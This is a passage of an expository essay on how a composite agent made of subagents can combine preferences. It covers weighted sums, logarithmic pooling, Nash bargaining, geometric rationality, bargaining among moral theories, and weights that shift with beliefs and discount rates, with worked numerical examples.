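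If a menu is finite and its frontier has more than one point, allowing lotteries produces a frontier of corners and flat edges. A plan at a corner maximizes the weighted sum for a range of weights, as the divided evening does for any working weight between 4/11 and 2/3. All the plans along an edge maximize the sum for the same pair of weights, so the arbiter needs another rule to choose among them. That rule could be fairness, so Alice and Bob can have the even split they want as long as it doesn't lower the weighted sum.

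### Subagents as probability distributions

The coalitions that Lee and colleagues model also start from a weighted sum, in this case of log probabilities. They chose log probability as the utility because training a language model amounts to maximising the expected log probability of its training text. If subagent i has distribution Pᵢ and weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the coalition's utility and distribution are

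U(o) = Σ βᵢ log Pᵢ(o) and P(o) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This way of combining distributions is called logarithmic pooling, and taking their weighted average is called linear pooling.

Lee and colleagues show that a subagent's gain in expected utility from joining equals

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far the coalition's distribution departs from the subagent's own. A subagent therefore gains if the coalition's distribution is less spread out than its own by more than the KL term. When the two parts of the person pool their distributions over evenings, each of which puts 70 per cent on the divided evening, each part gains 0.62 − 0.22 − 0.31, or about 0.09.

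Linear pooling cannot benefit every member, because an average of different distributions has more entropy than those distributions have on average. By the formula, the weighted total of the members' gains is then negative, so at least one member must lose.

With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails for a different reason. A subagent then gains only if pooling raises the probability of the outcome it favours, but the pooled probability always lies between the two subagents' probabilities. If one subagent gives an outcome a 60 per cent probability and the other gives it 90 per cent, an equal pool gives it 79 per cent. The less confident subagent gains 0.08 and the more confident one loses 0.25. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

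A third outcome makes a compromise possible. In the construction that Lee and colleagues use, every subagent puts most of its probability on a shared outcome, a little on a private favourite and almost none on the others' favourites. Pooling multiplies the probabilities, so the private favourites nearly vanish and the shared outcome becomes almost certain. Every subagent gains if the probabilities of the private favourites are small enough, for any weights that do not put everything on one subagent. However, a subagent made of smaller subagents can benefit from joining while one of its own parts loses.

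In these coalitions, the pooled distribution maximises the expected weighted sum plus its own entropy, not the weighted sum alone, so it keeps some probability on inferior outcomes. An agent that maximised only the weighted sum would choose the divided evening for certain and give each part a utility of −0.36, compared with −0.53 from pooling. The coalition improves on acting alone but does not reach the frontier, so the frontier argument does not describe it.

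### Weights for each problem

The frontier argument gives weights for each problem separately, so an arbiter can reach the frontier every time and still use different weights from one problem to the next.

Peitler and Schlag describe a rule that does this, which they call menu-contingent utilitarianism. On each menu, the arbiter rescales every subagent's utility so that the subagent's worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1, then adds the results. Suppose the person's employer adds the option of an all-night shift, which the resting part hates.

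| Option | Working part | Resting part | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work all evening | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Rest all evening | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Work until eight, then rest | 7 | 6 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Half-work on the sofa | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| All-night shift | 10 | −30 | – | 1.00 |

The person divides the evening when the shift is unavailable but works all evening when it is available, even though she never takes the shift. Adding the shift widens the resting part's range from 10 to 40, which reduces that part's weight to a quarter of the working part's. Each choice is efficient and maximises a weighted sum. But no fixed utility function over evenings fits both choices, because it would have to rank the divided evening both above and below working all evening.

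Peitler and Schlag do not regard such reversals as irrational. They cite Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. They also prove that any rule that satisfies the expected-utility axioms on every menu, respects unanimous preferences and treats members alike must depend on which other options are on the menu or on what the members think of options that are not. Menu-contingent utilitarianism depends on the other options on the menu. Their alternative rule rescales utilities against every option that could ever arise, so it depends on the members' views of unavailable options instead. Under that rule, if the all-night shift could ever arise, the person works all evening whether or not her employer offers it.

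The subagents could also fix the weights by making one deal in advance that covers every menu. The frontier argument would then apply to the whole plan, and an arbiter that rescaled utilities each evening could miss possible gains, as Alice and Bob did with two exchange rates. Such a deal requires the subagents to foresee the menus they will face, which Ngo considered unrealistic. Without that foresight, an arbiter can enforce every deal and still change the weights whenever a new option appears.

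## An arbiter that maximises a product instead of a sum

An arbiter's weights can depend on the menu even if it never rescales anyone's utilities. This happens under Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the subagents' gains over the disagreement point. Let uᵢ be subagent i's expected utility under a plan, dᵢ its utility at the disagreement point and pᵢ its share of the bargaining power, with the shares adding up to 1. Among the plans that leave no subagent below its disagreement point, the arbiter picks the one that maximises

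∏ (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ.

When all subagents have equal power, we can drop the exponents without changing the ranking. In the evening example, the disagreement point is half-working on the sofa, at (2, 2). The divided evening gives the working part a gain of 5 and the resting part a gain of 4, for a product of 20. A coin toss between the two extreme evenings gives each part a gain of 3, for a product of 9.

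When the subagents have equal power, the arbiter accepts a small percentage cut in one subagent's gain if it brings a larger percentage rise in another's. Percentages don't depend on units, so the arbiter never has to convert between the subagents' utility scales.

### Nash's conditions

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should agree on if they are equally skilled bargainers and know each other's tastes. He didn't start from the product. He set the utility of no agreement at zero for both people and looked for a solution that meets four conditions:

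- No available deal is better for both people than the chosen one.
- Removing deals that the two would not have chosen leaves the chosen deal unchanged.
- If the situation is symmetrical between the two people, they gain equally.
- Multiplying either person's utilities by a positive number makes no difference.

Only maximising the product satisfies all four conditions. Suppose we rescale both utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each person 1. All the available deals then lie on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards any deal above the line would raise the product. We can enclose the available deals in a large square that has one side on this line and is symmetrical between the two people. If every point in the square were available, the first and third conditions would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points doesn't change the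 choice, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

Without the symmetry condition, the subagents can have unequal power. Economists have disputed the condition about removed deals more often, because a person who loses a very good option might reasonably settle for less. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that another set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. This rule gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain that each could have had without pushing the other below the disagreement point. For the evening, it selects a lottery with a 92 per cent chance of the divided evening and an 8 per cent chance of resting throughout. So an arbiter can use a fair rule without maximising the product.

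### The weights behind a bargain

Every Nash bargain in which all subagents gain also maximises a weighted sum. Let s be the chosen point and u any other reachable point. With lotteries, the arbiter could move a small fraction ε of the way from s to u, which would change the logarithm of the product by about

ε Σ pᵢ (uᵢ − sᵢ)/(sᵢ − dᵢ).

This cannot be positive, because s already has the largest product. So no reachable point has a higher weighted sum than s if subagent i's weight is

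wᵢ = pᵢ/(sᵢ − dᵢ).

These are implied weights. A subagent has a high weight if it has a lot of power or gains little from the deal. For the divided evening, the weights are in the ratio 1/5 to 1/4, or 4:5.

We can check the formula on an example from Nash, in which Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. Bill starts with the first five objects in the table and Jack with the other four. In the bargain with the largest product, Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so their weights are in the ratio 1/12 to 1/5, or 5:12.

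| Object | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Bill's utility × 5 | Jack's utility × 12 | Ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 2 | 4 | 10 | 48 | Jack |
| Whip | 2 | 2 | 10 | 24 | Jack |
| Ball | 2 | 1 | 10 | 12 | Jack |
| Bat | 2 | 2 | 10 | 24 | Jack |
| Box | 4 | 1 | 20 | 12 | Bill |
| Pen | 10 | 1 | 50 | 12 | Bill |
| Toy | 4 | 1 | 20 | 12 | Bill |
| Knife | 6 | 2 | 30 | 24 | Bill |
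| Hat | 2 | 2 | 10 | 24 | Jack |

Each object goes to the person with the higher weighted utility. An observer who saw only this exchange could conclude that an arbiter was adding up utilities and counting Jack's 2.4 times as much as Bill's.

That observer would make bad predictions about other menus. Suppose two subagents have equal power and a disagreement point of (0, 0), and compare these menus:

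| Frontier | Nash choice | Implied weights |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ + u₂ = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1:1 |
| u₁/3 + u₂ = 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1:3 |

On both menus, each subagent gets half of the most it could get. Subagent 1 could get three times as much on the second menu as on the first, so its weight relative to subagent 2's falls to a third of what it was.

Each choice maximises some weighted sum, so the composite has one utility function in the one-problem sense. But no single set of weights fits both choices. Equal weights would select (3, 0) from the second menu, and weights of 1:3 would select (0, 1) from the first.

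A more complicated utility function doesn't help. Suppose each menu contains only its two end points and the lotteries between them. The arbiter picks the even lottery from both menus, but an expected-utility maximiser would do so only if it were indifferent between the two prizes in each. The composite would then be indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and between (3, 0) and (0, 1). It would therefore be indifferent between (1, 0) and (3, 0), although subagent 1 gets three times as much from (3, 0) and subagent 2 gets the same from both. The all-problems sense therefore fails for any utility function that rises with the subagents' utilities.

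The shifting weights give Ngo's two cake lovers the fairness they wanted. If Alice and Bob have equal power and would get nothing without a deal, the product is largest when they split ten cakes evenly. An even split still maximises the product if Alice's cakes turn out one per cent bigger, whereas maximising an equal-weight sum would then give her all ten.

### One objective without one expected-utility function

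The Nash arbiter has a single objective. With a fixed disagreement point, the product gives a complete and transitive ranking of all plans that leave no subagent below its disagreement payoff, but this ranking breaks the independence axiom. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a product of 0. A fair coin toss between them gives each subagent an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. The composite is therefore indifferent between the two outcomes but prefers the toss to either. The same thing happens without zeros. The outcomes (4, 1) and (1, 4) both score 4, and a toss between them scores 6.25.

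An expected-utility maximiser could also multiply, by taking u₁ × u₂ as its utility for each outcome. It would then average these products over the outcomes, so the toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would score 0. The Nash arbiter instead averages each subagent's utility over the outcomes first, then multiplies the averages.

The two procedures agree when every outcome is certain. If the disagreement point also stays fixed, u₁ × u₂ explains all the arbiter's choices. Once lotteries are available, its choices no longer maximise the expectation of any utility function. The arbiter may still compute one number for each plan and act on it, but this number isn't the expectation of a utility function, so the composite doesn't satisfy the inner sense either.

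### Atlanta, Boston and California

Scott Garrabrant regards such preferences as rational. He calls an agent geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric mean of its subagents' expected utilities. This is the Nash product with the disagreement point at zero. An expected-utility maximiser is the special case in which one subagent has all the weight. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo cites Garrabrant's arguments as an important reason for thinking that the outcome of bargaining need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

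Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so with only these options they would choose Boston. But Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and otherwise to Atlanta, since Bob already does so well out of the plan. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit the story:

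| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but mixing the same 80 per cent chance of California into both reverses their preference, which breaks independence.

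One objection is that a trader could exploit them. The trader lets them commit to the plan with Atlanta in it, waits until the offer falls through, and then asks for a penny to let them go to Boston instead. If they now prefer Boston, they pay to undo their own choice.

Garrabrant answers that they would refuse. They chose Atlanta because of how well Bob would do if the offer came, and they still take that possibility into account after learning that it won't come. He calls this being updateless. Even if they had never discussed what to do without an offer, they could work out what they would have agreed to beforehand and follow that.

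A critic replied that Bob still wants to live in Boston, and that the agreement has only changed his options. He must now choose between Atlanta and a Boston in which Alice is upset. The critic added that the couple could do better with insurance, under which Bob would compensate Alice for giving up Atlanta. Garrabrant accepted that the couple should maximise a sum if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate. He had used a large, permanent decision as his example because full compensation would be difficult.

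His answer protects the couple from the trader only if Bob keeps the agreement after luck goes against him. If he can reopen it, the couple bargain over Atlanta and Boston alone and choose Boston. An arbiter that holds Bob to the agreement would serve the purpose that Garrabrant assigns to updatelessness.

### Three objections to the product

Another critic thought the couple could keep a standard utility function by letting it depend on facts about the world, such as whether Bob got the offer. Atlanta could then score higher than Boston when he didn't get it. The couple don't need this dependence for a single plan. Their chosen plan implies weights of 1/2.2 for Alice and 1/8.2 for Bob, or about 3.7:1. With these weights, Atlanta scores higher than Boston whether or not Bob gets the offer, and California scores higher than both.

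The difficulty appears when we compare the couple's plans for different chances of an offer. With the utilities in the table, they choose Boston as their fallback if the chance is at most one third, and Atlanta if it is at least two thirds. In between, they draw lots. A utility function that fits all these plans would have to depend on how likely the offer was beforehand, as well as on whether it came. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about that probability for its own sake, so a utility function that depends only on what they care about can't fit the couple's behaviour.

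Several critics appealed to Harsanyi's theorem, which supports the weighted sum. One of them concluded that a product rule can be a sensible way for a group to decide, but that the result shouldn't be called a preference. Garrabrant asked why Bob should have preferences if the couple can't. Harsanyi's theorem can't settle this, because it assumes that the group satisfies independence, which Garrabrant rejects. But the critic is right that the product doesn't provide an expected-utility function.

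Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, doubted that a coalition of this kind would last, because its subagents might pick a leader at random and the coalition would then maximise that leader's utility. Ngo replied that picking a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier. He accepted that coalitions can collapse, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but argued that such countries tend to be overtaken by others.

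Drawing lots is wasteful when there is a compromise that both subagents prefer, such as the divided evening in the earlier example. But when there are only two options and the subagents disagree about which is better, there may be no such compromise. Suppose one AI cares only about turning at least 60 per cent of the universe into paperclips, and another cares only about turning at least 60 per cent into staples. They can't both succeed, and an even split satisfies neither. If they are equally powerful, a fair coin toss for control is the best deal they can make. Ngo's reply therefore works for agents that face many decisions, because their subagents usually have something to trade.

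### Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have studied the same rules for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The standard proposal picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the theories' scores, where each weight is the person's confidence in that theory. This requires a common scale for the theories, and critics doubt that one exists. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) instead treats the theories as bargainers and uses the person's confidence in each theory as its power pᵢ. The result doesn't depend on how finely we divide the theories. Two identical copies of a theory with powers of 0.2 and 0.3 have the same effect as one with a power of 0.5, because x^0.2 × x^0.3 = x^0.5.

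The disagreement point is harder to fix. Companies and unions can ask what will happen if their talks fail, but moral theories don't really hold talks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates:

- the worst available result for each theory
- the worst result for each theory among the options on the Pareto frontier
- a random dictator, with chances equal to the person's confidence in each theory
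- something outside the bargain, such as doing nothing

The choice of disagreement point can change the outcome. In the evening example, if the disagreement point is each part's worst available result instead of the sofa, it is (0, 0) without the all-night shift, and the divided evening has the largest product, at 42. If the person's employer adds the shift as an option, with utilities of (10, −30), the disagreement point becomes (0, −30). Working all evening then has a product of 300 and the divided evening 252, so adding the shift makes her work all evening even though she doesn't take it. Using the worst results on the frontier avoids this by excluding the shift, since working all evening is just as good for the working part and better for the resting part. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give this as a reason to prefer the frontier version.

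A badly placed disagreement point can also give control to a subagent with almost no power. Suppose one subagent has 99 per cent of the power but would get −1,000 without a deal, and the other has 1 per cent and would get 0. They can choose (1, 0), (0, 1) or a lottery between the two. The product is largest at (0, 1), because the stronger subagent gains about 1,000 either way and the weaker one gains only from (0, 1). In general, though, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the bargaining approach is less likely than the weighted sum to let an improbable theory determine decisions just because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a million doesn't change the outcome of a Nash bargain.

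They also examine the appeal of compromise. A donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals may want to split the money. If each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its cause receives, a weighted sum recommends splitting only in a tie, when it ranks every division equally. Nash bargaining can recommend a split even without a tie. But it ranks the split equally with a lottery in which each cause's chance of receiving all the money matches its share of the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as content with a lottery, and count this against the approach.

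### One decision or a whole plan

Their other main objection concerns where one bargain ends and the next begins. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in two theories. Total utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise the sum of wellbeing, slightly favours killing one and strongly favours the work on extinction. Common-sense morality slightly favours the homeless and strongly opposes killing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give these scores, with total utilitarianism's first:

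| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, with their worst results as the disagreement point, Jenny tosses a fair coin both times, and each theory has an expected score of 0. If they bargain over both decisions together, each theory gives way on the decision that matters less to it. Jenny then lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, and each theory scores 9.

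Nobody can bargain over an entire life at once, so the approach needs a rule for dividing life into separate bargains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider any such rule arbitrary. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem if all the theories score the decisions independently, because its weights are the same for every decision. Mainly because of this problem and the lotteries, they tentatively concluded that at least one version of the weighted sum was better. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) repeated this conclusion in a working paper with the same title. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), leaves the question open.

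*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends the bargaining approach with a different disagreement point. It models moral theories as traders in a market. Each theory receives a share of the person's resources proportional to her confidence in it, and if there is no deal, each spends its share as it likes. Confidence therefore affects the disagreement point and not the exponents, which are equal.

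The person splits her money in these proportions when the theories have nothing to trade, but may depart from the split when they do. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a donor torn equally between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If she spends half her money according to each theory, one half goes to fertility treatment and the other to contraception, and the effects cancel out. Spending everything on malaria nets is better according to both theories, and the Nash bargain selects that option.

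For decisions that can't be split, a lottery gives each theory a chance of deciding, and the theories can make deals before the draw. Suppose a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The person can save all the animals in one shaft, or do nothing and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. An even lottery gives them expected scores of 15 and 7.5, while doing nothing gives them 18 and 9, so they agree to do nothing. If chance would still decide after all deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the person could instead take the option most likely to win the draw. They disagree among themselves about whether the draw is acceptable.

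Their answer to Jenny's problem is that a bargain should cover all the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can settle both of her decisions at once, so the theories should bargain over them together. She cannot make a complete plan for the rest of her life, so the bargain does not extend that far. This boundary is principled, but it makes the weights depend on how far ahead the agent can plan. Two composites with identical subagents could behave differently because one can settle a week at a time and the other only an evening.

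### Fixed weights within one plan

A single binding bargain removes the conflict between the two menus in the earlier example. Suppose the subagents know they will face both menus, and suppose each one's total utility is the sum of what it gets from the two. Separate bargains give them (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5), for a total of (2, 1). If they bargain over both menus at once, subagent 2 takes everything on the first and subagent 1 takes everything on the second. The total is then (3, 1), which is better for subagent 1 and no worse for subagent 2. Both choices now maximise the same weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, for any weights between 1:1 and 1:3, such as 1:2.

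Within this plan, the composite behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. This follows from the frontier argument, since the whole plan is one point on one frontier. But the weights are specific to this plan. If the subagents had expected to face the first menu twice, they would have divided the total evenly, with weights of 1:1. The plan also needs enforcement, because subagent 1 gives up the first menu only if subagent 2 can't reopen the deal at the second.

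When subagents bargain over a whole plan, the result depends on which subagents take part. Garrabrant imagines a person who gives two thirds of her bargaining power to saving the world and one third to playing video games. She could be in any of five equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 5, and the good she does per hour of work is proportional to the number. If one subagent represents her wish to play across all five situations, she plays all the time in situations 1 and 2 and works all the time in the other three. But playing in situation 1 does nothing to satisfy her wish to play in situation 5. If each situation has its own playful subagent, with a fifth of the bargaining power given to play, she doesn't work at all in situation 1, and she works 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of the time in situations 2 to 5 respectively.

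Both plans maximise a weighted sum. With a single playful subagent, work scores higher than play in situations 4 and 5, lower in 1 and 2, and the same in 3. With five playful subagents, work and play tie in every situation, so every division of her time maximises the sum, and the bargain determines which one she follows.

In *Geometric UDT*, Abram Demski (2025) applies a single bargain to an AI that has to learn what people value. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that looks best by its initial beliefs and never revises those beliefs. Suppose the AI's designers think people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and the AI will soon be able to find out which. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis is scored only on what happens when it is true,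 the best policy is to find out what people value and act accordingly.

A problem arises if the value under each hypothesis also depends on what the AI would have done had the other been true. Making rainbows regardless of the evidence then has an average value of 100, while following the evidence averages 95. An updateless AI would therefore fill the world with rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. Demski proposes choosing the policy by bargaining between the two hypotheses, with following the evidence as the disagreement point. In this case neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the AI follows the evidence.

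Because the chosen policy is on the frontier, it still maximises expected utility for some initial probabilities, which Demski calls a fair prior. Here the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 and puppies 10/19, instead of one half each. All the policies then have the same expected utility, and the bargain selects the one that follows the evidence. Demski contrasts this with Garrabrant's proposal, which gives up the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

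Maximising the product fails if two subagents want exactly opposite things. Any plan that raises one above the disagreement point pushes the other below it, so under any plan both would accept, both gains are zero. The whole product is then zero, however much the other subagents would benefit, and the arbiter has no reason to choose a plan that helps them over no deal at all. Demski suggests that when opposed hypotheses are common, the policy might only need to be efficient for a winning coalition of them.

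## Weights that change over time

When subagents disagree about what is likely to happen, an efficient arbiter has to shift their weights as evidence comes in. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves a theorem about how the weights must move when a machine acts for two people. The theorem also applies to an arbiter with two subagents.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

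If the robot halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. They could instead have the robot give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each believes they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, which gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this bet. It halves the cake if each person's weight is less than twice the other's. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, it gives that person the whole cake, whatever the colour. At exactly 2:1 the two options tie, so the robot could let the colour decide between them, but the person with the lower weight would still never get more than half the cake, and so would expect at most 20.

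The bet does maximise an equal-weight sum if the robot adds up what each person expects before anyone sees the cake. It scores 27 + 27 = 54, and halving the cake scores 40. Each person's expectation has one part for a red cake and one for a green cake, so we can regroup the sum by colour. With u₁ for Alice's utility and u₂ for Bob's, the robot should maximise

0.9 u₁ + 0.1 u₂ if the cake is red, and 0.1 u₁ + 0.9 u₂ if it is green.

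The weights start at 1:1 and move to 9:1 after a red cake. At 9:1, giving Alice the whole cake scores 270, halving it scores 200 and giving it all to Bob scores 30.

The size of the shift depends on how much the two disagree. If each were only 60 per cent sure, a red cake would move the weights to 3:2, and the robot would still halve it. Neither would want to bet the whole cake, since each would expect only 18 from the bet.

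### The general rule

At each step, an efficient arbiter chooses the action x that maximises

w₁ P₁(o | do(a)) E₁(x) + w₂ P₂(o | do(a)) E₂(x),

where o is everything it has observed so far and a is everything it has done. Each term has three factors:

- w is the subagent's weight at the start, which never changes.
- P(o | do(a)) is the probability that the subagent gave to these observations at the start, supposing that the arbiter took these actions. The "do" means that a subagent gets no credit for predicting the arbiter's own choices.
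- E(x) is the utility that the subagent expects if the arbiter does x now and follows the plan afterwards. The arbiter calculates it from that subagent's own beliefs, updated on the observations.

The product of the first two factors is the subagent's current weight. The rule is recursive because E(x) depends on the arbiter's later actions, so the arbiter has to choose its last action first, for every history that could lead to it, and then work backwards.

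Every efficient plan follows this rule for some pair of starting weights. If the subagents share beliefs, P is the same for both and drops out, leaving the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

Critch acknowledged that it can seem odd for the arbiter to give more weight to a subagent's interests just because its predictions were good. The theorem derives this rule from efficiency alone, without assuming that good forecasters deserve more. If the weights moved in any other way, both subagents would want to make a further bet with each other.

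The shifts also accumulate. Suppose a bakery delivers a cake on each of two days. Alice thinks each cake has a 90 per cent chance of being red, whatever colour the other one is, and Bob thinks each has a 90 per cent chance of being green.

| Cakes so far | Weights, Alice to Bob | Latest cake goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9:1 | Alice |
| Green | 1:9 | Bob |
| Red, red | 81:1 | Alice |
| One of each | 1:1 | Half each |
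| Green, green | 1:81 | Bob |

Under this plan, each person expects a total of 54.9. Two separate bets, with the weights reset to 1:1 on the second morning, would give each of them 54. Carrying the weights over is better because the two people share the second cake if each has been right once, and half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one.

These gains exist only according to Alice's and Bob's own beliefs. If the cakes are in fact equally likely to be red or green, betting a whole cake gives each person an average of 15, which is worse than halving it. The theorem also assumes that the two have already learned what they can from each other. If Alice thought Bob had seen the bakery's order book, she would change her forecast, and Critch suggests she might even give up some weight in exchange for his information.

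### One agent that doesn't know whose world it is in

Critch and Russell's proof gives another interpretation of the changing weights. It uses a single agent that believes a hidden coin toss determined what kind of world it lives in. If the coin landed heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and if it landed tails, the world works as Bob believes and only his counts. By their mixture lemma, a policy is efficient for Alice and Bob if and only if it is the best policy for such an agent for some odds on the coin, and those odds are the starting weights.

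If the coin is fair, seeing a red cake raises the agent's probability of being in Alice's world from 50 to 90 per cent. Giving Alice the whole cake then has an expected utility of 27, compared with 20 for halving it and 3 for giving it to Bob. So the agent acts exactly as the robot does, but it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that has updated its beliefs and kept the same utility function.

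This satisfies the one-problem sense, but only with a utility function that depends on whose world is real. That function would suit Demski's AI, which doesn't know whether people value rainbows or puppies. But Alice and Bob don't doubt what they value, since each wants cake whether or not they are right about its colour. Critch calls the hidden coin "merely a fiction" that ties the facts about the world to whose utility ought to count.

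The imaginary agent's prior isn't a real belief of the composite either, because its weights depend on the utility scales. Doubling the numbers on Alice's scale would lower the agent's starting probability for her world to one third without changing what the robot does.

A utility function that depends only on shares of cake can't explain the robot's behaviour. When the cake is red, the robot would rather give Alice the cake with a crumb missing than give Bob all of it. When the cake is green, it has the same preference with Alice and Bob swapped. These choices conflict in the same way as those of the person who alternated her evenings and turned down the chocolate. A function that fits both choices has to depend on the colour of the cake or on the hidden coin, and neither Alice nor Bob cares about those for their own sake. If the function may depend only on what the subagents care about,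 the robot has one efficient plan but no single utility function.

Critch also suggests that someone who combined several outlooks in this way would come to favour one set of values as evidence came in. To that person, the change might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

### Subagents with different discount rates

Weights sometimes have to change even when everyone agrees about the facts. A discount factor is the number by which an agent multiplies a reward's value for each period of delay. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Jackson and Yariv studied groups whose members have different discount factors, and they also apply their results to the competing motives of one person.

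They imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share every reward and add up their utilities with equal weights. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. Suppose the couple must choose between 10 units of utility each on Tuesday and 15 each on Wednesday.

| When they decide | Weights, Constantine to Patience | Score for 10 on Tuesday | Score for 15 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
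| Monday | 1:1 | 13 | 13.35 |
| Tuesday, with equal weights again | 1:1 | 20 | 19.5 |
| Tuesday, with weights multiplied by discount factors | 0.5:0.8 | 13 | 13.35 |

On Monday the couple plan to wait for the larger reward. If they use equal weights again on Tuesday, they take the smaller one, although neither has changed their mind.

Jackson and Yariv showed that any weighted sum produces this bias towards the present if the members have the same tastes but different discount factors. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value. This is hyperbolic discounting, which researchers often use to describe individuals. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person who keeps abandoning her plans may be combining several motives, each consistent by itself.

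A compromise discount factor doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one subagent cares only about today and another cares equally about all days. Both prefer rewards of 11, 4 and 16 over three days to rewards of 10, 10 and 10, the first by 11 to 10 and the second by 31 to 30. But an arbiter with a discount factor of 0.5, halfway between theirs, scores these schedules 17 and 17.5 and picks the one both subagents like less. Jackson and Yariv proved that a group that respects unanimous preferences and is consistent in their sense must follow a single member's discount factor.

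Their sense of consistency is stricter than keeping to a plan, because it also requires the group to rank future rewards in the same way whatever the date, as Millner and Heal (2018) pointed out in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. Without that requirement, a group can keep to its plan if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period, as in the last row of the table. By the tenth day, Patience's weight is about 110 times Constantine's. Millner and Heal presented this rule as the only way to choose the weights, but a correction with the same title (Ma, 2023) gave an example in which other weights also work.

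Jackson and Yariv note that discount factors behave mathematically like probabilities, with dates in place of possible states of the world. The two rules for changing weights are therefore similar. One multiplies each subagent's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, and the other by its discount factor. But the consequences for unity differ. The couple's whole plan maximises a single function, which multiplies the utility of each day's reward by 0.5ᵗ + 0.8ᵗ, where t counts days from Monday. This function depends only on what they get and when, which is all either of them cares about. So no hidden coin is needed, provided they keep counting from Monday when Tuesday comes.

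### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose for a group whose members have different discount factors. Sixty participants made a series of choices between payments to three group members. Tokens of different colours stood for payments in different periods, and a member's discount factor determined how many cents each colour was worth. In one pair of choices, one member had a discount factor of 0.2 and another had 0.9. The third received the same amount either way.

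| Choice | Earlier payment, in cents | Later payment, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens now or 160 next period | 105 and 105 | 32 and 144 |
| The same choice, one period later | 21 and 95 | 6 and 130 |

The total is higher for the earlier payment in the first choice and for the later payment in the second. More than a third of participants chose the earlier payment in the first choice and the later one in the second. Across all such choices, three quarters of participants showed a bias towards the present, and only one participant was consistent. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports that about a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the rest also cared to varying degrees about how it was divided.

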